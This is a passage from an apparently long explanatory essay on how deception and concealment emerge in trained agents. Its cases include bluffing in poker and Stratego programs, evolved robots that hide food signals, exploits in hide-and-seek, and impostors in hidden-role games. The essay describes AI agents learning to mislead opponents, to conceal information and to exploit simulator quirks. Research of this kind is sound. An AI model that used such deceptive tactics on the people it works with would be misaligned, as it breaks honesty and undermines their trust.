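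The team also played Solly against language models. Over 1,000 hands each, Solly won 60% against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Both models calculated probabilities from their own digits, bid accordingly, and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. GPT-4.1 never rebid. Solly bluffed without having learned from human examples, while the language models, which learn from human text, mostly didn't, the opposite of what one would expect if bluffing came only from human examples. The researchers speculate that the models were following poker advice on the internet, much of which recommends folding all but the best hands. But this was one small game with one style of prompt, and language models may well bluff under other conditions.

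When two copies of o3 played Liar's Poker at the same table as Solly, one copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues think the losing copy's honest bids revealed its digits to the winning copy, which took the bids at face value.

### How DeepNash learned Stratego

Each Stratego player arranges their hidden pieces before play starts and then tries to capture the other's Flag. When pieces meet, both players reveal them and the lower rank leaves the board. The Spy is weak but can capture the highest piece, the 10, if it attacks first. A player can therefore gain a lot by misleading the opponent about which piece is which.

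Ordinary self-play tends to cycle through strategies in games like this, as it does in the much smaller game of matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If the matcher favors heads, the other player learns to favor tails, the matcher then switches to favoring tails, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

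DeepNash's training algorithm, Regularized Nash Dynamics, stops the circling in three steps, which it repeats.

1. *Change the reward.* The algorithm picks a reference policy and charges each player for choosing an action more often than the reference does. The other player receives the charge. If *r* is the original reward, *a* the player's action and *a′* the opponent's, the new reward is

   r′ = r − η · log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ) + η · log( π_opp(a′) / π_opp,ref(a′) ),

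   where π is a player's current policy and η sets the size of the charge.
2. *Learn in the changed game.* Actions that do better than average become more likely. Because of the charge, this process settles at a single point instead of circling.
3. *Update the reference.* The point where learning settled becomes the new reference policy.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this on matching pennies with η = 0.2 and a reference in which both players choose heads 99.9% of the time. Learning settles with the matcher choosing heads 89.6% of the time and the other player 26.3%. Using those policies as the new reference and solving the game again gives about 47% and 39%, and a third round gives about 48% and 50%. The policies approach the equilibrium even though the first reference was almost as far from it as possible.

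For Stratego, a deep neural network replaces these percentages. It places the pieces, chooses the moves and estimates who will win. DeepMind trained it for 7.2 million steps of 768 games each, about 5.5 billion games in all. The proof of convergence applies to the idealized algorithm, and the evidence that the algorithm also works at this scale is how well the network plays.

The input to DeepNash's network includes its own pieces, the last 40 moves, and what each player can deduce from the rules about the other's pieces. For example, a piece that has moved can't be a Bomb or the Flag. These deductions cover only what is logically possible, but they identify which of DeepNash's pieces are still hidden, which is useful for bluffing with them.

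After the main training, another stage set move probabilities below 3% to zero, because rare blunders add up over long games. The team also added a filter to remove obvious mistakes during play. Together with de Boer's search for weaknesses, these adjustments are the main human help beyond the rules and the reward, and none of them supplied games to imitate.

In April 2022, DeepNash played 50 ranked Stratego matches against people on Gravon, an online games platform, and won 42. This put it third in both the 2022 and the all-time rankings. The opponents may not have been as strong as the rankings suggest. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that most players had left Gravon by then, and that only 25 appear in its final ranking for 2022. The opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy,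 so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

Perolat and colleagues describe three bluffs from the Gravon matches. In one, DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with an unidentified piece, as if it were the 10. The opponent led the piece toward their Spy, attacked with the Spy and lost it, because the piece was a Scout, one of the weakest in the game. In another match, DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that the opponent took for a bluff, so the opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. In the third, DeepNash brought a Scout close to the opponent's 10, as if the Scout were the Spy. The threat let DeepNash capture a 5 with its 7 a few moves later.

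The Scout that chased the 8 is the best of these examples because the opponent attacked it with a Spy, which they had little reason to do unless they suspected it was the 10. But the three bluffs are a small selection from 50 matches, and Perolat and colleagues don't report how often such bluffs occurred or failed. It would also help to know how often DeepNash chases an 8 with the real 10, because the false threat works only if enough of the threats are real, as in Kuhn's game.

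Better numbers are available for concealment. In one Stratego position, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8 and was behind on material, but none of its remaining pieces had been revealed and only two had moved. It still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won. In another position, DeepNash could have captured a 6 with its 9 but gave that move zero probability. Perolat and colleagues think this was because the capture would have revealed the 9.

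### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, a Stratego program that trained on about 160 million games against itself and no recorded human games. Training took a week on 16 graphics processors and another four days on four, and cost less than $8,000. The researchers estimate that training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

Ataraxos uses one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. As in DeepNash, a penalty discourages policies from becoming too predictable too early, but Ataraxos gradually reduces the penalty and the size of its learning steps during training. Reducing the penalty too quickly produced fast early progress, but the policy became much less random and often easy to exploit. This is indirect evidence that the program needs to hide its intentions, although unpredictability is not the same as bluffing.

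Ataraxos also has a belief network, which learned from the self-play games to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples several possible arrangements from this network and plays out every legal move for up to 40 moves, using its move network for both sides. The simulated opponent has only the information a real opponent would have, so the estimated value of a bluff takes into account the replies of a player who can't see Ataraxos's hidden pieces. This is closer to planning a deception than anything in DeepNash, which doesn't search. But the belief network represents the opponent's pieces, not what the opponent believes about Ataraxos, so intentional deception remains doubtful here too.

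The researchers tested Ataraxos over 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom they describe as the most decorated Stratego player of all time. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and he had three weeks to find weaknesses. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. These results are much stronger than DeepNash's, and they are strong evidence that a program doesn't need human examples to handle hidden information well.

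The evidence about Ataraxos's bluffs consists mainly of players' impressions. Players told the researchers that its moves make its pieces hard to identify. It uses some bluffs less often than people do, but uses others that people consider too risky. Its arrangements of pieces have less recognizable structure than human ones, and it more often puts its Flag in a back corner, a position people think is hard to defend. It surrounds the Flag with Bombs only about two-thirds of the time. Leaving the Flag unprotected in some games helps conceal it in the others, because the opponent can't assume that it is behind the Bombs.

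Experts found Ataraxos's bluffs unfamiliar, which would be surprising if it had copied expert play. But their impressions are weaker evidence than a count of bluffs would be, and players who have just lost badly may mistake good calculation for cunning. The records of the games against Niemeijer are public, so other researchers could check these impressions.

Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces per player, gives more indirect evidence. According to Sokota and colleagues, playing it well requires more bluffing, including making strong pieces look weak. A version of Ataraxos without search won 50-game series against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. The version with search then played the top-ranked player, Niemeijer, and won 31 games, lost 14 and drew 5.

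### Learning to inform a partner in Hanabi

Sokota and colleagues also applied their method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. The players share one score, up to 25, for building five colored stacks in ascending order. On each turn, a player gives a teammate a hint about the teammate's cards, discards a card or tries to play one.

Ataraxos again trains by self-play from scratch with a gradually declining penalty, then adds a belief network and search. After two days of training on one graphics processor, plus a day for the belief network, it averaged 24.65 points in the two-player game and reached the maximum score in 78% of games. With three players, it averaged 24.86 and reached the maximum in 90%.

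The researchers don't analyze individual hints, but players who can't see their own cards could hardly score this well without useful information from each other. A Stratego program gains when its opponent is wrong about its pieces, but in Hanabi a teammate's mistake lowers everyone's score, so training favors hints that teammates can use. The search results also suggest this, as Ataraxos achieved a perfect score in 27% of five-player games without search and in 58% when all five players used it.

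This comparison suggests that the reward decides whether a learner informs or misleads, but it is not a controlled experiment, because the rules, networks and training settings also differed between the two games. Hanabi's shared reward gives players no reason to lie, but its rules also forbid false hints, so a player can mislead only by choosing which true hint to give.

In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game, one player, the landlord, competes against two peasants, who share the result but can't see each other's cards. Anything a peasant plays may therefore inform both a partner and an opponent. Ataraxos beat the previous best programs at this game too. Sokota and colleagues suggest that search is especially useful to the peasants because it improves their coordination. Against an opponent without search, however, it raised the peasants' average score by about 0.12 and the landlord's by about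 0.10, a difference well within the margin of error.

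## Evolved robots that hid food signals or sent false ones

In Lausanne, Switzerland, Sara Mitri, the engineer Dario Floreano, the evolutionary biologist Laurent Keller and their colleagues ran a more controlled comparison than the one between Stratego and Hanabi. They used the same small mobile robots and the same task throughout, and varied only which robots shared an arena and which ones reproduced.

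The group published two experiments that popular accounts tend to merge. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) compared four breeding schemes and reported deceptive signals under one of them. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) returned to that scheme and found that the robots mainly hid information. The headlines were nearly identical, but MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) covers the 2007 experiment, while Yong's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* (2009) covers the 2009 one.

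Some retellings changed or added details. Popular Science (2009) reported that 1,000 robots in 10 groups learned to lie, but there were 100 groups of ten. Gizmodo described cheats that signaled food while standing at poison, and "hero robots" that died to warn the others. Neither appears in the 2007 paper, where poison lowered a robot's score.

### The arena and the robots

A colony of ten robots starts at random positions in an arena three meters square. Food and poison sit near opposite corners, and both glow red, so a robot's camera can't tell them apart from a distance. They differ only in the paper disc on the floor beneath them, gray for food and black for poison, which a robot detects when it drives over it. A trial lasts one minute, divided into 1,200 steps. A robot gains a point for every step on the food disc and loses one for every step on the poison disc.

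Only eight of the ten robots fit around the food, and they sometimes push each other away. Each robot has a ring that can glow blue, which the others can see. Emitting the light carries no direct penalty, so it is what economists call cheap talk. The light could help other robots find the food, but a robot that attracts others may lose its own place.

A very small neural network controls each robot. Its inputs are the food sensor, the poison sensor, and the amounts of red and blue in each quarter of the camera's view. Its three outputs set the speeds of the robot's two tracks and turn the light on or off. Every input connects directly to every output, and the light goes on when the weighted sum of the inputs is above zero. The network's only memory comes from the food and poison signals, which fade after the robot leaves the disc, halving in about 0.7 seconds.

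The 2007 network had 30 connection weights, and the 2009 network had 33 because it had an extra input with a constant value. Each robot's genome was a string of bits that encoded its weights. The first generation's genomes were random, so those robots had no built-in way of finding food or signalling with the light. In every generation, the researchers tested 100 colonies, selected a fifth of the 1,000 robots as parents, then recombined and mutated their genomes to make the next 1,000. They did this for 500 generations and ran each experiment with 20 separate populations.

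All of this took place in a physics simulation. In 2007 the researchers loaded evolved genomes into real robots, which behaved the same way. People designed the arena, the scoring and the breeding scheme, but the robots had no recorded behavior to copy, and the score included no term for the blue light.

### Who shares an arena and who reproduces

In 2007, Floreano and colleagues varied how related the robots in a colony were and how they selected parents. Each colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The parents were either the 200 robots with the highest individual scores or every robot from the 20 colonies with the highest average scores. This gave four treatments, and the researchers also ran each one with the blue lights disabled as a control.

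| Robots in a colony | Who reproduces | Where the robots lit up | Scores compared with lights disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | At the food, or at the poison | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | At the food, or at the poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | At the food, or at the poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Away from the food | Lower |

Mitri's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), puts the gains at 7.1% to 16.7% and the loss at 4.7%.

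A robot that lights up at the food helps the others but puts itself at some disadvantage. When colonies reproduce together, that help raises the colony's score and therefore the robot's own chances of reproducing. When the others are clones, the help goes to robots with the same genes. In the remaining case, where unrelated robots compete as individuals, the signal helps only rivals.

The honest signals took two forms. Among clones bred by colony, 12 of the 20 populations lit up mainly near the food and moved toward blue light. The other eight lit up near the poison, and in seven of those eight the robots moved away from blue light. The thesis scored populations by the share of time they spent at food minus the share they spent at poison. Those that signaled food did better, scoring 0.43 compared with 0.33 for those that signaled poison, but none of these populations switched during the last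 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal or only its response would have broken the match between the two and lost points.

In the other two honest treatments, robots lit up about a fifth of the time when they detected poison, compared with 82.3% among clones bred by colony. Four populations in these two treatments switched to signaling food.

Blue light therefore came to mean "food" in some populations and "poison" in others by chance, without a designer assigning either meaning. This fits Skyrms and Barrett's account of where signals get their content, since the robots in these treatments had interests in common. In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller later found a similar role for chance in 20 new populations of cooperating robots. Two signaling strategies emerged, depending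 on the order in which new traits appeared. The more complex strategy was less efficient, but populations that used it won when the researchers made the populations compete.

The unrelated robots bred as individuals were the exception, and tended to light up far from the food in all 20 populations. In 17 of the 20, robots still moved toward blue light, even though this should have led them to the wrong places.

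Floreano and colleagues suggested a two-stage explanation. Early on, robots lit up at random, and because they gathered at the food, there was more blue light there, so moving toward it helped them find food. Lighting up elsewhere then evolved as a decoy that kept rivals away from the food. The researchers had some evidence for the first stage, but the second was still a guess. Robots forced to light up at random did evolve to approach blue light. The attraction also declined over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if it was left over from the first stage and had become less useful.

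### How an accidental cue faded

Mitri and colleagues tested this account in 2009 with unrelated robots bred as individuals. They began with a random-light control, in which every robot lit up with probability 0.5 at each step, whatever its genes, so movement could evolve but signaling couldn't. As the robots got better at finding food and staying there, the area around the food became brighter, and from the third generation on it was significantly brighter than the rest of the arena. After generation 9, the robots reliably moved toward blue light. The light was a cue, meaning that it revealed the food's location without having evolved to do so.

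To measure how much the light gave away, the researchers ranked the four quarters of each robot's view by how much blue they contained, until the robot reached the food. They then counted how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest, and so on. If these proportions are p₁ to p₄, the index is

H = − Σ p_q · ln p_q,  I = (H_max − H) / H_max,

where H_max = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 is the uncertainty when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter. The index is 0 when the light says nothing about direction and 1 when it gives the direction perfectly. For example, if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time, I would be 0.12.

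This index measures how well the light predicts the direction of the food. Unlike the measure that gave −1 bit for a bluff at poker, it can't be negative, and a light that reliably shone everywhere except at the food would also score high. A low value means that the light had become uninformative, but the index alone can't show whether the light pointed the wrong way.

In the main experiment, the lighting could also evolve. For the first three generations, robots lit up about half the time wherever they were, because random weights are as likely to produce a positive sum as a negative one. Information rose as the robots crowded around the food and peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. By then, a robot that lit up at the food attracted rivals to a place with room for only eight, so selection began to favor robots that stayed dark there.

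A single weight can produce most of this behavior. For example, if the constant input adds 0.3 to the sum for the light and the camera inputs add nothing, the light is on by default. If the weight from the food sensor is −0.8, reaching the food brings the sum to −0.5 and the light goes off.

Information fell steeply between generations 16 and 46, and from generation 23 onward it was significantly below the level in the random-light control. After generation 52, robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison, and in nearly every generation they were less likely to do so than elsewhere in the arena.

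The robots' response to light changed later than their lighting did. Mitri and colleagues measured attraction by placing a robot diagonally from a stationary lit robot, 35 cm away in each direction, and subtracting the share of tests in which it retreated from the share in which it approached. Attraction rose until about generation 36, about 20 generations after information had peaked, and then fell until about generation 200. From generation 36 on it averaged 0.06, compared with 0.2 in the control, so the robots approached the light only slightly more often than they avoided it.

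### Why the light never went dark

In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% lit up more than half the time they were there. The lights never stopped giving some information about the food's location. If evolution had simply optimized the signals, no robots would have lit up near the food.

According to Mitri and colleagues, this happens because the pressure to hide depends on how strongly other robots respond to the light. A robot that lights up at the food is worse off only if others respond. As more robots stay dark, the light becomes a less reliable sign of food, so robots benefit less from approaching it and their attraction to it weakens. Lighting up at the food then does a robot less harm, so selection against it weakens.

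Mutation continues at the same rate. Each of the 264 bits in a genome has a 1% chance of flipping, so a new robot carries two or three changes on average, and some of these turn the light back on. The population settles where selection removes such robots about as fast as mutation creates them. This balance is not a Nash equilibrium, unlike the bluffing rate in Kuhn's poker game, because a robot would still do slightly better by staying dark at the food. Mutation keeps the population from staying dark there altogether.

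The robots' varied responses to blue light fit this account, because weak selection lets very different behaviors coexist. In the last ten generations, 32.6% of the robots avoided blue light and 36.1% were more than twice as attracted to it as the average.

Direct evidence that the selection pressure weakened is modest. The researchers estimated the pressure in each generation from the correlation between how often robots lit up near the food and how well they scored. The pressure was stronger in generations when robots were more attracted to light, but the correlation between pressure and attraction averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

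The researchers also tested the effect of mutation by cutting the rates of mutation and recombination a hundredfold from generation 250 on. They couldn't do this from the start, because with so little variation the robots never learned to forage well. The thesis and the journal article state the mutation rates differently, but by the thesis's figures the change left about one mutation for every 40 new robots. Robots then lit up near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%, which supports the idea that mutation was producing part of the remaining light.

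However, neither the amount of information nor the attraction to blue light fell. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots foraged better and crowded more densely around the food. Each robot could switch off its own light but could not control how many others gathered there, so the larger crowd revealed about as much as before, even though fewer robots lit up.

### Relatedness by degrees

The 2007 experiment compared only clones and unrelated robots. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, tested the range between them. Each colony had eight robots, but only six could fit at the food. They defined relatedness as the probability that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender, which is 0.75 in a colony of seven clones and one outsider. They evolved 30 populations at each of five levels of relatedness, breeding the best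 individuals.

Biologists have a standard prediction for such cases, Hamilton's rule, which says that a gene for helping others spreads when

r · b > c,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the recipient, and *r* their relatedness. Here the cost is the risk of losing a place at the food and the benefit is finding it sooner. More closely related robots should therefore send more reliable signals.

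The researchers measured reliability with the same index as before, but counted only the steps in which a robot could see some blue light. Across the 150 populations, relatedness correlated with reliability at 0.58 and with foraging scores at 0.64. Scores rose as relatedness went from 0 to 0.75, then leveled off. The correlation between relatedness and scores disappeared when the researchers made robots blind to blue light, so the signals probably caused it, rather than some other effect of breeding clones.

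In an earlier simulation with a similar result, Mirolli and Parisi (2005) had foraging agents evolve signals about edible and poisonous objects. The signals seemed to improve when agents communicated more often with their siblings. Mitri's thesis treats this result as only indicative because it lacked statistical analysis.

How often the robots lit up was a poor guide to their honesty. Populations that lit up more scored higher if the robots were clones (correlation 0.88) but lower if they were unrelated (−0.49). Relatedness did not significantly affect the total amount of light, but it shifted the light toward the food and away from the poison and other areas.

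Mitri and colleagues also ran the experiment with a penalty of 0.04 points for every step a robot had its light on. Reliability and scores still rose with relatedness, so both honest and unreliable signals evolved even when signaling lowered a robot's score.

### Concealment or deception

Switching off the light at the food is concealment, because it removes a cue without sending a false one. The blind robots provide good evidence that this behavior evolved because of its effect on other robots. Their lights could evolve freely but couldn't influence other robots, and among unrelated robots, the lights of blind colonies indicated the food's location more reliably than those of sighted colonies.

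Whether robots also evolved to mislead depends on the light they emitted away from the food. If a robot lights up far from the food and a rival approaches, leaving the first robot more room to feed later, this fits Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception, because the rival responds as if the light meant food, there is no food there, and the signaler benefits. The 2007 paper called this strategy deceptive.

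Mitri's thesis retracts the 2007 claim of deception. It reprints much of the 2007 text, but the passages on this treatment no longer contain the word "deceptive", and the introduction says that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" and were instead concealing information. The lighting data support the thesis. If robots lit up away from the food as a decoy, selection should have pushed lighting there above the random rate of one half. Mitri and colleagues instead describe a general fall in lighting, greatest near the food. Robots that stop lighting up at the food will be lit mostly in other places, without any selection for false signals.

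The other reason to suspect deception was that robots with working lights scored lower in 2007 than robots without them. The thesis attributes this loss to the 2.3% of robots with the most extreme responses to blue light, which scored close to zero. Most of the others did about as well as the best. The low scorers can explain only part of the loss, because even if all the other robots had matched the highest average score, 0.29, the overall average would have fallen by about 2%, less than half of the 4.7% shortfall.

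The 2010 experiment leaves the same gap. Unrelated robots that could see blue light scored lower than unrelated robots that were blind to it. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the accidental information, but blind robots could never have used that information, so losing it can't explain why the blind robots did better. Lights away from the food may have misled some robots, or seeing blue light may have given mutations more ways to do harm, since a bad weight on a blue input has no effect on a robot that never sees blue.

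Concealment is well established, while false signaling is plausible but unproven. The group reported selection pressure on lighting near the food, which is the right measure for concealment but not for deception. A direct test of deception would check whether robots that light up away from the food score higher because of it. Some lights must have misled rivals, but that is functional deception only if the lighting evolved because it misled them.

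Intentional deception is much easier to rule out here than in the poker and Stratego programs. A robot's inputs are two floor sensors and eight color readings, plus a constant in the later version. Only the blue in the camera image gives any indication of what another robot has seen or is about to do. The network also has no layers between input and output in which to build a model of a rival's beliefs.

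The behavioral test of intention described earlier, which asks whether the same policy would still be needed if the outcome were guaranteed, gives different results for evolution and for the individual robot. Among blind robots, light is guaranteed not to attract company, and evolution under those conditions did not suppress the light in the same way. But a robot from a seeing population placed among blind ones would still go dark at the food, because its weights are fixed and it responds only to the paper under its sensors.

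## Hiding places and hidden roles in multi-agent reinforcement learning

The Lausanne robots learned to turn off their lights near the food, although their score had no term for light. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, by contrast, the designers rewarded staying out of sight. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents against each other. "Autocurricula" are the challenges that competing learners create for each other, as each improvement by one side gives the other a harder problem.

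### What the hiders and seekers learned

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents can move, grab nearby objects, and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents see only what is in their line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of them.

A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers can't move and nobody scores. After that, each hider gains a point per step if all the hiders are out of sight and loses a point if a seeker can see any of them. Each seeker gets the opposite score. A hider can score from −144 to +144, not counting a 10-point penalty for straying too far outside the play area. No part of the reward depends on boxes or ramps.

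All the agents shared one neural network, which learned from scratch by self-play. During training, a second network estimated how much reward each agent could still expect, using information about the whole arena, including what the agent couldn't see. When Baker and colleagues removed this extra information, training with the same computing budget never got past the third strategy in the table. People supplied the rules, the reward and the training setup, but no recorded games.

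| Strategy | Team | Approximate total games played |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From early in training |
| Building forts out of locked boxes | Hiders | 25 million |
| Moving ramps to the forts and jumping in | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the play area | Hiders | 110 million |
| "Box surfing" to the forts | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking every box before building a fort | Hiders | Later, in response to box surfing |

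In box surfing, a seeker climbs a locked ramp onto a box, grabs the box and rides it to the fort. This works because a quirk of the simulator lets agents push themselves along whether or not they are touching the ground. Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers had expected hiding, chasing and forts, but not box surfing. OpenAI also acknowledged that it hadn't known its environment allowed some of the agents' strategies.

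The game counts are approximate. Baker and colleagues also report that hiders in their standard setup took 132.3 million games, or 34 hours, to learn to lock ramps. The later strategies also depended on varied arenas. With one agent per team and no walls, hiders learned only to run away and to use boxes as movable shields.

### Barriers, hiding places and decoys

These agents can hide without deceiving. One way to check whether a strategy is deceptive is to ask whether it would still work against an opponent who knew the hidden fact. The bluff in Kuhn's poker game would fail against a player who could see the Jack. A locked fort works just as well against seekers who know exactly where the hiders are, because the seekers score only by seeing them. The fort even gives away the hiders' position, and the seekers learned to bring ramps to it.

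In hide-and-seek, a hider that slips behind a wall before the seekers start moving is relying on concealment, which would fail if the seekers knew where to look. The designers asked for this behavior. The hiders discovered forts for themselves, but forts are barriers, which work even when the seekers know where the hiders are.

The hiders could deceive the seekers by building a fort in one room and hiding in another, and a seeker could deceive the hiders by approaching one side of a fort to lure them out of the other. Baker and colleagues describe no such decoy or feint in the main game or its variants. In one variant, the seekers earned points by collecting food and the hiders lost points when they did. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders instead pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and boxed them in.

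The researchers might have missed a decoy, however. Their statistics tracked how far agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked, which wouldn't distinguish an occupied fort from an empty one. But the game gives hiders little reason to build decoys, because a secure fort protects them whatever the seekers believe. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes, and a second fort would have taken even longer.

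A game called "physical deception" comes much closer to rewarding a decoy. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) used it as one of the tests of a new training method. Several cooperating agents know which of several landmarks is the target. An adversary also wants to reach the target but has to infer which landmark that is from how the others move. The cooperating agents score more the closer one of them is to the target and the farther the adversary is from it. *Coding for Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which reuses the game, says the cooperating agents need to learn to spread out and cover every landmark.

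Suppose two cooperating agents stand at two landmarks, one at each. The adversary can't tell which landmark is the target, so its probability for the true one stays at 1/2. On the information measure that gave −1 bit for a bluff at poker, the agents' positions carry log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0 bits. The positions hide the target without making the wrong landmark look more likely. The agents can't do better against a rational adversary, since it can always ignore their positions and guess.

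The agents could do better against an adversary with predictable habits. For example, if the adversary tends to follow whoever moves first, they could head for the wrong landmark first. Lowe and colleagues warn that agents in competitive games often overfit to their opponents in this way, learning policies that may fail when the opponents change. An agent that misleads its training partners may therefore have learned only to exploit their weaknesses. To reduce overfitting, Lowe and colleagues train several policies for each agent and pick one at random for each game.

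Both games rewarded players for keeping an opponent from seeing or reaching something. Games with secret roles typically reward winning instead, and a player who passes for a member of the other team is more likely to win. The Werewolf program mentioned earlier learned from logs of human play, so it may have copied its disguises from them. The programs in the next three games had no human play to copy.

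### Rescue the General

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) tests whether agents disguise themselves without a reward for doing so. In its game, Rescue the General, blue soldiers try to rescue a general, red soldiers work against them, and green soldiers are neutral. The soldiers act without knowing who is on which team. The paper is inconsistent about whether this applies to the red soldiers, because one description says they can see everyone's role.

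The researchers trained some red teams on the ordinary reward and others with a bonus for misleading the other players about their role. The method, Bayesian belief manipulation, estimates what an observer would conclude from a soldier's actions and rewards the soldier when that conclusion is wrong. Suppose an observer thinks a soldier is equally likely to be red or blue, then sees it do something blue soldiers do 60% of the time and red soldiers 20% of the time. The probability that the soldier is red falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 1/4. If the soldier is red, its action carried −1 bit of information about its role, as the bluff did about the hand.

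Chen and colleagues call this kind of training deceptive reinforcement learning, and contrast it with deception that emerges without being rewarded. The red soldiers with the bonus often misled others, but this didn't help them much. Their average score was −7.21, compared with −8.71 for red soldiers without the bonus. The blue soldiers took longer to learn to beat them but eventually won as reliably.

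Without the bonus, the red soldiers did not learn to disguise themselves. The researchers suggest that either deception helps the red team less than expected or an effective disguise is hard to learn. The small gain from the bonus favors the first explanation, but there are also good reasons to take the second seriously.

A bluff in Kuhn poker is a single action that earns a reward immediately, even against a random opponent, whereas a red soldier has to keep up its disguise for many steps before it benefits. The disguise also helps only after other soldiers have learned to recognize red behavior and react to it, just as the robots gained nothing by hiding their lights until other robots had started to follow them.

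The neutral green soldiers, by contrast, were honest at first but became increasingly deceptive, although they were not rewarded for it. This surprised the researchers and is the most interesting result on emergence. It is unclear why it happened. The green soldiers may have benefited from passing for members of another team, or they may have started to act like another team for some unrelated reason. Only the first explanation would make this deception in the functional sense. One could distinguish the two explanations by training green soldiers among players who can see everyone's role and checking whether the behavior still appears.

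### Impostors that avoid witnesses

Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) created *Hidden Agenda*, a game inspired by *Among Us*, a video game about finding saboteurs in a crew. Four Crewmates refuel their ship by collecting fuel cells, while one Impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. The Impostor knows everyone's role, but each Crewmate knows only their own. The players vote on whom to jail whenever a Crewmate outside the beam's range witnesses an attack, or after 200 steps without a vote. The Crewmates win by delivering enough fuel or jailing the Impostor, and the Impostor wins if only one Crewmate is still active.

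Each member of the winning team gains 4 points, and each member of the losing team loses 4. The researchers added smaller rewards to speed up learning. Crewmates gain 0.25 points for picking up or depositing fuel and lose 1 if the Impostor freezes them, and the Impostor gains 1 for each Crewmate it freezes. An Impostor would earn no direct reward for collecting fuel to look innocent.

The agents learned together by reinforcement learning, without examples of human play. During training, they had help that a player wouldn't have. The part of the system that estimated future reward received everyone's role and position, and each agent's network was also trained to predict the hidden roles. The researchers removed this help after training. They also chose the game's settings to maximize the variety of strategies.

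In ten training runs of a billion steps each, the Impostor usually won by freezing Crewmates in five runs, and the Crewmates usually won by voting in three and by refueling in two. Without the extra help in training, all ten runs ended with the Impostor winning by freezing. Kopparapu and colleagues explain that the winning side won so efficiently that the losing side got too little feedback to learn a response. The red soldiers in Rescue the General may have been stuck in a similar way, which would explain why they didn't learn to disguise themselves even if doing so would have helped.

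In some runs, the Impostor learned to freeze only isolated Crewmates. This is concealment, because an attack without witnesses doesn't reveal the attacker or trigger a vote. The Impostor received no specific reward for avoiding witnesses. But isolated Crewmates may simply be easier to hit, and Kopparapu and colleagues did not test how much of the behavior was due to the votes.

The Impostor may also have learned to blend in. In the runs that the Crewmates won, their networks learned early to identify the Impostor, but by the end of training their predictions were about equally good across runs with all three outcomes. The researchers presume this was because the Impostor had improved, but they didn't measure whether it came to behave more like a Crewmate.

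One might expect outright deception in the voting, which lasts 25 steps. Everyone can see how the others voted in the previous step, but only the final votes count, so earlier votes serve only as signals, and an Impostor could use them to cast suspicion on someone else. Kopparapu and colleagues describe a game in which the Impostor failed to freeze a Crewmate it had been following. The group couldn't tell which of the two had attacked, and jailed the Crewmate. After the next failed attack, the Impostor voted first for its intended victim and then for a confused player who was voting for someone already in jail, but the Crewmates voted the Impostor out.

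A human player who voted this way would probably be trying to frame someone. But a final vote against any Crewmate makes the Impostor less likely to be removed, even if no other player pays attention to that vote. Establishing deception would require showing that the Impostor's early votes changed the Crewmates' votes and that training reinforced those early votes because they had this effect.

### Pretending not to know in Avalon

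The best evidence of deception in a secret-role game comes from DeepRole, a program that plays *The Resistance: Avalon*. In *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) tested it in the five-player version, which has three members of the Resistance and two Spies. The Spies and one member of the Resistance, Merlin, know which team everyone is on. The other two players know only their own role.

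In each of up to five rounds, a player proposes two or three people for a mission, and all five players vote on the proposal. If they approve it, the people on the mission secretly choose whether it succeeds or fails. Members of the Resistance must choose success, and a single Spy can make the mission fail. The Spies win after three failed missions or five rejected proposals in a row. If three missions succeed, one of the Spies, the Assassin, guesses who Merlin is. The Spies win if the guess is correct, and the Resistance wins if it is wrong.

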